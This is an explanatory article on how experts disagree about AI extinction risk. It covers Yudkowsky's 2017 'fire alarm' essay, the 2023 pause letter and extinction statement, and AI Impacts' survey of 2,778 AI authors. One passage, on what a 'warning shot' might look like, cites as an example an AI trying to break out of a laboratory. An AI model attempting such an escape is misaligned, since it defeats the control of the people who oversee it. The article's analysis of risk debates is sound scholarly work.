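# Expert disagreement on AI extinction risk since the 2023 statements

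## The 2017 forecast and what it said about expert opinion

Experts disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and their estimates of the probability differ by orders of magnitude. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed two public warnings: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety. The warnings raised the question of how much researchers in the field now agreed.

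Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that no signal short of a working artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ever make it plain to everyone that AGI was close and that it was time to act. He based the prediction on an idea from social psychology and on his low opinion of what experts can foresee.

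### The smoke-filled room

The psychology in Yudkowsky's essay comes from Latané and Darley (1968). *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* studied how the presence of other people affects a person's response to a possible emergency. Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke, and varied who was with them. Yudkowsky's essay and *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, give the same figures for the results.

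| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | 38% (three groups of eight) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, independently of the others, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large.

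The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately worry but each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. No student wants to look panicky over something harmless, so each hides any worry and glances at the others, who are doing the same. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, gives two reasons why people who know their own calm is an act believe that everyone else's is real. People overestimate how much of their alarm shows, so they think they look more worried than the rest. And even people who see that everyone looks alike tend to attribute their own behaviour to fear of embarrassment and other people's to real unconcern. Miller and McFarland found in 1987 that participants who did not understand an assignment, but were too embarrassed to ask the experimenter for help, thought the others had kept quiet because they understood it.

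Besides pluralistic ignorance, *Bystander Apathy* lists a second cause, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will take on the burden of going first. A signal that everyone hears can correct pluralistic ignorance, but it doesn't remove that hope. This matters little in a burning building, where each person leaves to save himself, but it may matter a good deal for AI safety, where one person's work benefits everybody.

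Later research also limits the effect to certain situations. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis which found that the presence of others made less difference when people perceived the situation as dangerous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can even make people more likely to intervene. Someone intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts recorded by security cameras in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The smoke-filled room experiment is therefore best read as a finding about people who cannot tell whether they are in danger. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that people will be in that position as AGI approaches.

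### Why an alarm works, and why AGI may not have one

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of fire. He cannot recall a single time he left a building because of an alarm and there was actually a fire, and smoke from under a door is a much better indication. Yet people sit through the smoke and get up for the alarm. If they stayed because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at the alarm.

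He argues that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Nobody who walks out after the bell rings will look foolish. He uses "fire alarm" to mean any signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable, even if the signal is weak evidence.

Research on real fires supports this in part. *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (2009), a review of evacuation studies by Kuligowski, an engineer at the US standards agency NIST, found that people are more likely to conclude that there is a fire when the cues are unambiguous, when they come from an official source and when other people are visibly reacting. Frequent false alarms make people less likely to reach that conclusion. People also do not reliably leave as soon as an alarm sounds. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating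 Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (1994), Proulx filmed drills in four Canadian apartment buildings whose residents had received a memo that a drill would take place that week. Residents set off anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm began, and most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes. Because of the memo, the delays probably overstate how slowly people respond to an unexpected alarm, but common knowledge alone does not seem to be enough to make people act. A reader who commented under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have been drilled to do so since childhood, and that training might make people respond even to an unclear sign of AGI.

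Yudkowsky grants that there may be warning signs before AGI, but he expects them always to be open to dispute. When a computer does something impressive for the first time, observers learn both that AI has advanced and that the task was easier than it looked, and they have no good way to tell how much of each. The problem is worse because the first tasks computers master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that did not generalise easily, and Yudkowsky thinks people learned mostly about chess from the result. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, impressed him more because its methods looked relatively general, but he concedes that anyone could publicly argue the opposite.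 Nobody knows how long before AGI a victory at Go should come, because we can observe only one history.

Past milestones support his point. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on the essay, lists several that people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), making art and driving cars. AI has since achieved them, but this did not lead to wide agreement that AGI was near. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory. Such an event could frighten many people and still leave them arguing about what it meant.

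By 2017, leading researchers had published their own criteria for believing that AGI was near, which Yudkowsky thinks are useless as alarms. They would believe it when they could personally see how to build an AGI with current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when their systems seemed smart in ways that still felt magical to them. Companies pay frontier researchers to do difficult things, so the work will keep feeling difficult. Yudkowsky also equated an AI that seems smart in conversation with one that is already an AGI. A later commenter remarked that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore already an AGI. The question has no agreed answer, which fits Yudkowsky's general claim that such signs are arguable but counts against his equating conversational ability with AGI.

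### What experts can and cannot foresee

An obvious reply is that the public may be confused but the people who build the technology will see it coming. Much of the essay is an attack on that reply, and it begins with history. In 1901, Yudkowsky writes, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. (Yudkowsky believes that Fermi also said "fifty years" in 1940, but admits that he did not keep the citation.)

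Cases chosen because the experts were wrong cannot show how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky draws the narrower conclusion that not seeing how to build a technology is weak evidence about when it will arrive. People also said flight was decades away when it really was, and the thought behind the prediction, roughly "I don't see how to do this", feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two.

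Another commenter put this mathematically. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, each roll has a 1-in-20 chance of ending the game, so the player always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, a forecast of "still decades away" can be reasonable every time a person makes it and still be badly wrong at the end. On this view, Wright could have made his error without any special failing, though Fermi's 90% confidence that something was impossible was a much stronger claim than the die player would make.

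A breakthrough happens when the best-informed people in the world are able to make it, but most researchers judge how close it is from average knowledge. Three months before his reactor first ran at the University of Chicago, Fermi no longer thought a reactor was impossible or remote, because he was inside the project and could see how to build one. A physicist outside the project would probably still have said it was fifty years away. If that is right, insiders and outsiders should disagree most sharply just before a breakthrough, and a poll of the whole field will mostly reflect the outsiders' views.

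Yudkowsky adds that researchers judge future progress by how hard their current tools are to use. He asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can reproduce in a week a neural network result that the whole research community could once barely achieve. The most common answer was five years.

The closest evidence to a direct test of experts is an anecdote from a conference, where a panel of famous AI researchers was agreeing that AGI was very far off, except for two who stayed quiet. Yudkowsky stood up and asked for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists ventured answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun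 refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60%. Within a few months they had improved to around 70%, so the prediction had not yet been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left.

He concludes that the panel's confidence about the long run was not based on any model of progress. He reasons that if the panellists could say what would be impossible in ten years, they should have been able to list what would be impossible in two. The argument has force, but the anecdote supports it less well than he suggests, because it is one man's recollection of one session. The panellists may also have kept quiet, as he half admits in a joke, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his company to work on whatever they named. And a researcher can be unsure which tasks AI will be able to do within two years but still have decent grounds to think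 it won't be able to do all of them within twenty.

Miller explains that when members of a large group cannot observe most of their peers, they judge the group by its most visible members, who are often unrepresentative. The conference scene illustrates this in a way the smoke-filled room cannot, because a research field has thousands of members. A student in the audience would have seen a row of eminent people nodding and might easily have missed the two who were not.

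Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who presented work at two major machine learning conferences in 2015. Its results bear on every later attempt to measure expert opinion. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 121 years. They asked a random subset when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers had no means of making such an estimate and were producing one under social pressure to sound sober.

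Commenters on the essay offered a less damning explanation for the gap. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be automated especially late would be. They gave each job a later date than the one before, so they may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later still. The gap would then be partly an effect of question order. But if question order can move a field's collective forecast by 77 years, that is also a reason to doubt the forecast.

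### Four claims that events can test

"So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period," Yudkowsky wrote. The forecast contains at least four claims that later events could support or undermine:

1. No event before a working AGI will create common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting is due.
2. Experts will remain divided until very late. Even when it becomes respectable to say that AGI is fifteen or ten years off, others will object that they still do not know how to build it, and heads of major research groups will still dismiss the worry as folly.
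3. Speaking up will stay socially costly, because anyone who urges action will risk looking stupid or frightened.
4. Action will not follow. People who say "later" now will say "later" again after the next advance.

Any of these could hold without the others. A statement signed by enough famous people might make it respectable to voice the worry and still leave experts as divided as before. Governments can act on a danger that experts still dispute. And everyone could agree that action was due, then wait for somebody else to take it.

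The claims are also unequally supported. For the fourth, Yudkowsky relies on what he calls the law of continued failure, which holds that an institution careless enough to ignore an obvious problem will not become competent at the next warning. He also draws on his experience of raising money for MIRI, where people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. This evidence is suggestive but thin. The details in the second claim come from a scenario that he says he made up to be concrete, and he allows that a surprise might change matters, though he cannot see how.

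A harder problem is that "until very late" has no date. Continued disagreement among experts in a given year fits the forecast, but it fits equally well with AGI being far away or the danger being small. A clear alarm before AGI would refute Yudkowsky's forecast, but the absence of one can only support it gradually.

He offers readers a way to check the theory on themselves. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and thinks a particular policy is the right response to it. If acting then feels quite different, doubt about other people was holding you back, since the probability has not changed.

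### Nearness and extinction are different questions

The 2017 essay is about whether people will recognise that AGI is near, while the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is about whether AI could wipe out humanity. How soon a person expects AGI does not determine how dangerous they think it is. For example, someone may expect it within five years and think it harmless.

People conflate the two partly because Yudkowsky did. He wanted readers to start working on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and the prospect of AGI arriving soon is alarming only to someone who already believes that an unaligned AGI would be disastrous. Yudkowsky largely takes that belief for granted in the essay. One commenter complained about a related assumption, that AI would quickly surpass human ability, and others replied that he had argued for this elsewhere.

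Leaving aside disasters from AI that falls short of AGI, the chance of extinction from AI by a given date is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, would put the risk at 5%. So would someone who puts those chances at 10% and 50%, even though the two disagree about how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

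The terms for that number are loose, and a few definitions help:

- *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI causes human extinction. Many surveys widen the outcome to include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their figures then cover futures in which people survive but have lost control for good.
- *Catastrophe*, in the forecasting studies, means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Most such events would not be extinction.
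- *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in extinction or a comparable disaster. People who quote one often leave out the date and what counts as doom, so two P(doom)s may not answer the same question.

Definitions of AGI vary between surveys. Those that cover every task or every occupation set a higher bar than "nearly all cognitive work" because they include physical labour.

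### Who counts as an expert, and how to measure agreement

Four groups are commonly called "experts". AI authors are researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or journals, whatever their speciality. They know the technology, but most have no particular training in forecasting or safety. Safety specialists have thought longest about how AI might go wrong, and many chose the field because they were already worried. Staff of AI companies come closest to the insiders in Yudkowsky's argument because they see systems before the public does, but they also have careers and often money at stake. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on politics and economics. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Yudkowsky doubted that it would help, suspecting that the best forecasters would say "could be tomorrow,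 could be decades" all the way through.

Agreement within or between groups can mean different things depending on the measure. The median is the middle answer. The spread is how far apart the answers are, for instance the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The share above a threshold is the proportion of respondents who put the risk at or above some level, such as 10%.

The median, the spread and the share above a threshold can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. Suppose nine researchers all put extinction risk at 5%, while in a second group of nine, four say 0.1%, one says 5% and four say 50%. The median is 5% in both groups, but the first has no spread, while the highest answers in the second are 500 times the lowest. Nobody in the first group reaches a threshold of 10%, compared with four in the second. If the threshold is 1%, all nine in the first group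 reach it, compared with five in the second. For a decision about whether to act, the share above a threshold is often the most useful figure, since people who say 5% and people who say 50% may well favour the same precautions.

Common knowledge is harder to measure than any of these, because a survey would have to ask respondents both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Miller describes an early study in which the two differed. Around 1930, Daniel Katz surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. Yet they consistently voted to keep minorities out, each believing that most other members objected.

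## What the 2023 statements said and who signed them

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, two nonprofits had published warnings about what such systems might lead to, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers. The Future of Life Institute asked for a great deal in the first warning, and few people at the leading AI companies signed it. The heads of three of those companies did sign the second, in which the Center for AI Safety asked for very little.

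### The pause letter of March

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, though the press took it up a week later. It calls on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies cannot agree on one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It also calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

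The letter asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Propaganda and lost jobs were near-term worries in 2023. Replacement and loss of control come closer to extinction, but the letter never uses that word. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, advised the institute's staff on the text. He told WNYC Studios that he saw a "non-negligible" risk of AI disrupting democracies in the short term, and that advances already in progress could lead to a loss of control in the coming years.

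More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some DeepMind engineers. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The total on its website is now 31,810. The early counts are unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media ahead of time and people maliciously added false names before the institute improved its checks.

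*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose 2023, New York Times) noted that the letter had few signatures from the leading AI laboratories. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going.

Many of those who did sign had doubts about the text. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signers for their reasons. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signer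 had not read all of it. The respondents shared a wish to slow the industry down and to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

The sample is small, leans towards MIT and leaves out everyone who ignored the email, so we can't use it to estimate how common such doubts were among all the signers. But it shows that a person could reject most of the letter and still sign it. The institute also conceded in its FAQ that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

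### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton explained his resignation on Twitter on 1 May. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He denied that he had left to criticise the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton's resignation points to a reason for silence that the smoke-filled room experiment leaves out, though one resignation is not evidence of what the field believed. The students in the experiment were afraid of looking foolish, whereas Hinton was concerned about how speaking out would affect his employer, Google. Even if everyone in AI had known that everyone else was worried, Google's staff would still have had to consider the effect on the company. Hinton, an eminent scientist of 75, could solve this problem by resigning, but that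 would be much harder for a researcher at the start of a career.

### The sentence of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word warning on 30 May. Its signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or about what to do. He thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

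The approach attracted signers whom the March letter had not. Roose counted more than 350, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists among the signers people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and scientists behind AlphaGo and every version of GPT. The center confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

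The 350 signers included people who were not AI researchers. Roose described them as people working in AI, but the press release also mentions philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. The center sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it lists Altman in the second group.

Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The most notable absentee was Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus was also missing, although he had just testified to the US Senate in favour of more regulation. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the absentees, LeCun above all, rejected the idea that AI threatened extinction. But not signing is weak evidence of disagreement,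 since some people may not have heard of the statement in time or may avoid group statements.

### What a signature commits a person to

The sentence doesn't include a probability of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is comparable to the death tolls of the deadliest pandemics in history. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore sign as consistently as someone who puts it at 50%. At one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to 800,000, and the comparison with pandemics starts to look weaker unless the person also counts the future generations who would never be born.

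Signatories who made strong demands did not necessarily think extinction was likely. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the March letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. He opposed any system more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who thought the risk was far higher might still prefer to continue development under supervision, perhaps because he expected less careful developers to take over if the careful ones stopped.

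The statement, read literally, presupposes some risk of extinction, but one signer did not believe there was any. Two days after it came out, the security expert Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had paid attention to the comparison, and thought that pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI belonged "in the same bucket". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements. Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could kill everyone, also signed, as Sullivan reported for Fast Company. We don't know how many other signers read the statement as Schneier did, but his case shows that signing it did not necessarily mean believing that AI posed even a small risk of extinction.

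The sentence also gives no timeline. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, supposed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Schneier agreed with them. The list of signers cannot settle whether they were right, because a signer could expect AGI in five years or in fifty. For the same reason, the signatures are not evidence about whether AGI is near.

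The sentence did not specify how AI might cause extinction. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen*, a professor of AI complained that warnings without a specific pathway leave people with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it. The signers had different dangers in mind. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) about threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to longer-term catastrophe. Phillip Isola of MIT, who signed both statements, had told Struckman and Kupiec that he worried most about countries turning AI into a weapon.

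The signers also disagreed about policy. Altman wanted governments to license the largest models and favoured an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy, but his company kept developing AI. Bengio and Russell had asked companies like his to pause development for six months. All three could sign the statement because it doesn't specify what should be done or who should do it. For the same reason, it does little to counter diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes someone else will act first.

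The list, published on 30 May 2023, shows that some serious AI researchers were concerned about extinction. But it cannot show the median or spread of researchers' probability estimates, or the share of the field above any threshold, because it only includes people who agreed to sign. Suppose the world had 10,000 AI researchers and all 350 signers were among them. The signers would make up 3.5% of the field, and the other 96.5% could hold any view. To find out what the rest thought, someone had to ask a sample of researchers for their estimates, including those who would never sign a statement.

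### A deliberate attempt to make worry acceptable

In a short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The center also intended the statement to remove that obstacle and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took such risks seriously.

This is very close to the language of the 2017 essay, as was Hendrycks's diagnosis. He told Roose that even people within AI mistakenly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many researchers would express concern in private. If he was right, the field suffered from pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of names was a sensible remedy because it showed each reader who was worried and that everybody else had seen the list too.

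How the organisers collected names also made it easier to sign. They first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Those employees didn't have to be the first to speak out, and a junior engineer could point to a Turing Award winner on the same list. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, had already seen a similar benefit in the March letter, which he thought gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

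The statement is still not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because it does not establish that it is time to act. The center was trying to make it common knowledge that many respected people were worried. That makes speaking up more acceptable, but it does not settle whether AGI is near or what anyone should do. The statement is therefore most relevant to Yudkowsky's third claim, that speaking up would stay risky, and much less relevant to his first, about how near AGI is.

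It is also hard to say how much difference the statement made. Hendrycks was describing a problem that his own organisation was trying to solve, and he didn't measure it. The most famous signers had already made their concerns public. Bengio and Russell had signed the March letter, Hinton had resigned from Google four weeks earlier, and Altman had testified about the risks to the Senate in May. Signing alongside others probably helped less prominent researchers more. The list could also lead a student who once thought that no serious researcher was worried to conclude that nearly all of them were.

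### Headlines and governments

News outlets reported a statement about priorities as a factual claim. The BBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and Schneier was surprised by the coverage. The organisers had encouraged this reading by heading their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". But a person can think two dangers both deserve priority without thinking they are equally likely or equally bad.

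Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said on the day of the statement that he wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. By 7 June, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, though he wanted to avoid "scaremongering". He had already discussed existential threats, among other risks, with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement, according to the official account of the meeting, which Panickssery reposted in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023).

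Other leaders soon quoted the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. Sunak quoted it on 26 October in a speech his office published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), but he placed a complete loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". Bengio (2023) submitted the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* to a US Senate forum on AI risk, held on 6 December, whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". By then, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in March would have ended, but the leading companies had not paused.

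## October 2023: the survey of 2,778 AI authors

In October 2023, less than five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked thousands of AI authors to estimate that risk. It promised to anonymise the results, so respondents had little to lose by sounding alarmed or complacent.

Katja Grace has led this survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), since 2016. The 121-year and 44-year forecasts in Yudkowsky's essay come from the first edition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025.

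### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues listed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. About 1,600 of the addresses did not work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. To their knowledge, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

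The people most afraid of AI may be the keenest to answer a survey about its risks. To reduce this bias, Grace and colleagues gave the topic in their invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They also offered payment, to give people with no special interest in the subject a reason to spend about 16 minutes on the survey. In a pilot, they offered $50 to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone.

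The researchers randomly chose which questions each respondent saw. This kept the survey short and let them test how much wording mattered by phrasing the same question differently for different people.

### The questions and the answers

Every respondent was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and to say "how positive or negative" they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

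Near the end, each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction. The general version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one.

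| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Respondents gave more high answers to the extinction questions. The 25th and 75th percentiles were 19 points apart on the general version, so at least a quarter of those respondents answered 19% or more. The gap was 29 points on the loss-of-control version.

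About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Because so many AI authors expect things to go well and still see a real chance of disaster, a public argument between "optimists" and "doomers" misrepresents the field.

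The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This looks odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no respondent gave contradictory answers, but two groups with consistent views should have produced this result only by chance.

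Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small difference between the groups' answers was enough to double the median. Slightly under half of respondents gave at least 10% on the general version, so the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control version, the share was about four percentage points higher, at slightly over half, so the median was 10%.

### Why the mean is three times the median

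Newspapers could truthfully report the average answer to the general question as either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean. In an invented sample with the same median and mean, nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 144 divided by 9, or 16%. Four of the nine gave at least 10%. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 1% and 20%, which are 19 points apart, as in the real survey.

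The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The three most worried people in this sample contribute 125 of the 144 points, and if the most worried of them changed his answer from 70% to 7%, the mean would fall to 9%. The median would stay at 5% after that change, and it would also be 5% if all three had said 10%.

The mean answer for extremely bad outcomes on the overall-impact question was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% on the extinction questions. It was lower even though respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would arrive and could count any extremely bad outcome, not only extinction. The format may explain the difference, because someone who has to spread 100% over five outcomes has less room for a very high answer than someone who fills in a single blank.

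### Before and after the 2023 statements

Grace and colleagues ran the 2022 survey between June and August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before anyone had signed either of the 2023 statements. They ran the next survey in October 2023, after these events, with nearly identical questions, so the two surveys come close to a before-and-after measurement of the field's views.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
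|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2022 and 2023. The medians on the extinction questions were also unchanged, and their means changed by about a percentage point or less. The mean for "extremely bad" fell, as did the share of respondents who gave it at least 10%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this probably does not explain the fall, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as everyone else.

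In a little over a year, the combined forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI authors expected the technology much sooner than before, but they were no more worried about its consequences.

The statements evidently did not persuade many AI authors to raise their estimates, but that was not quite the Center for AI Safety's aim. Hendrycks believed that many researchers were already worried and kept quiet about it. The 2022 results support him and show that concern extended well beyond "a handful of doomers". Months before the pause letter, at least half of the AI authors who answered already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

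Two of the survey's questions came close to testing for pluralistic ignorance, but it could not test for this directly because it did not ask respondents what they thought their colleagues believed about the risk. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the *timing* of high-level machine intelligence, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". They also asked how far people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, but if respondents had other researchers in mind as well as the public, many of them may have underrated how much informed concern there was.

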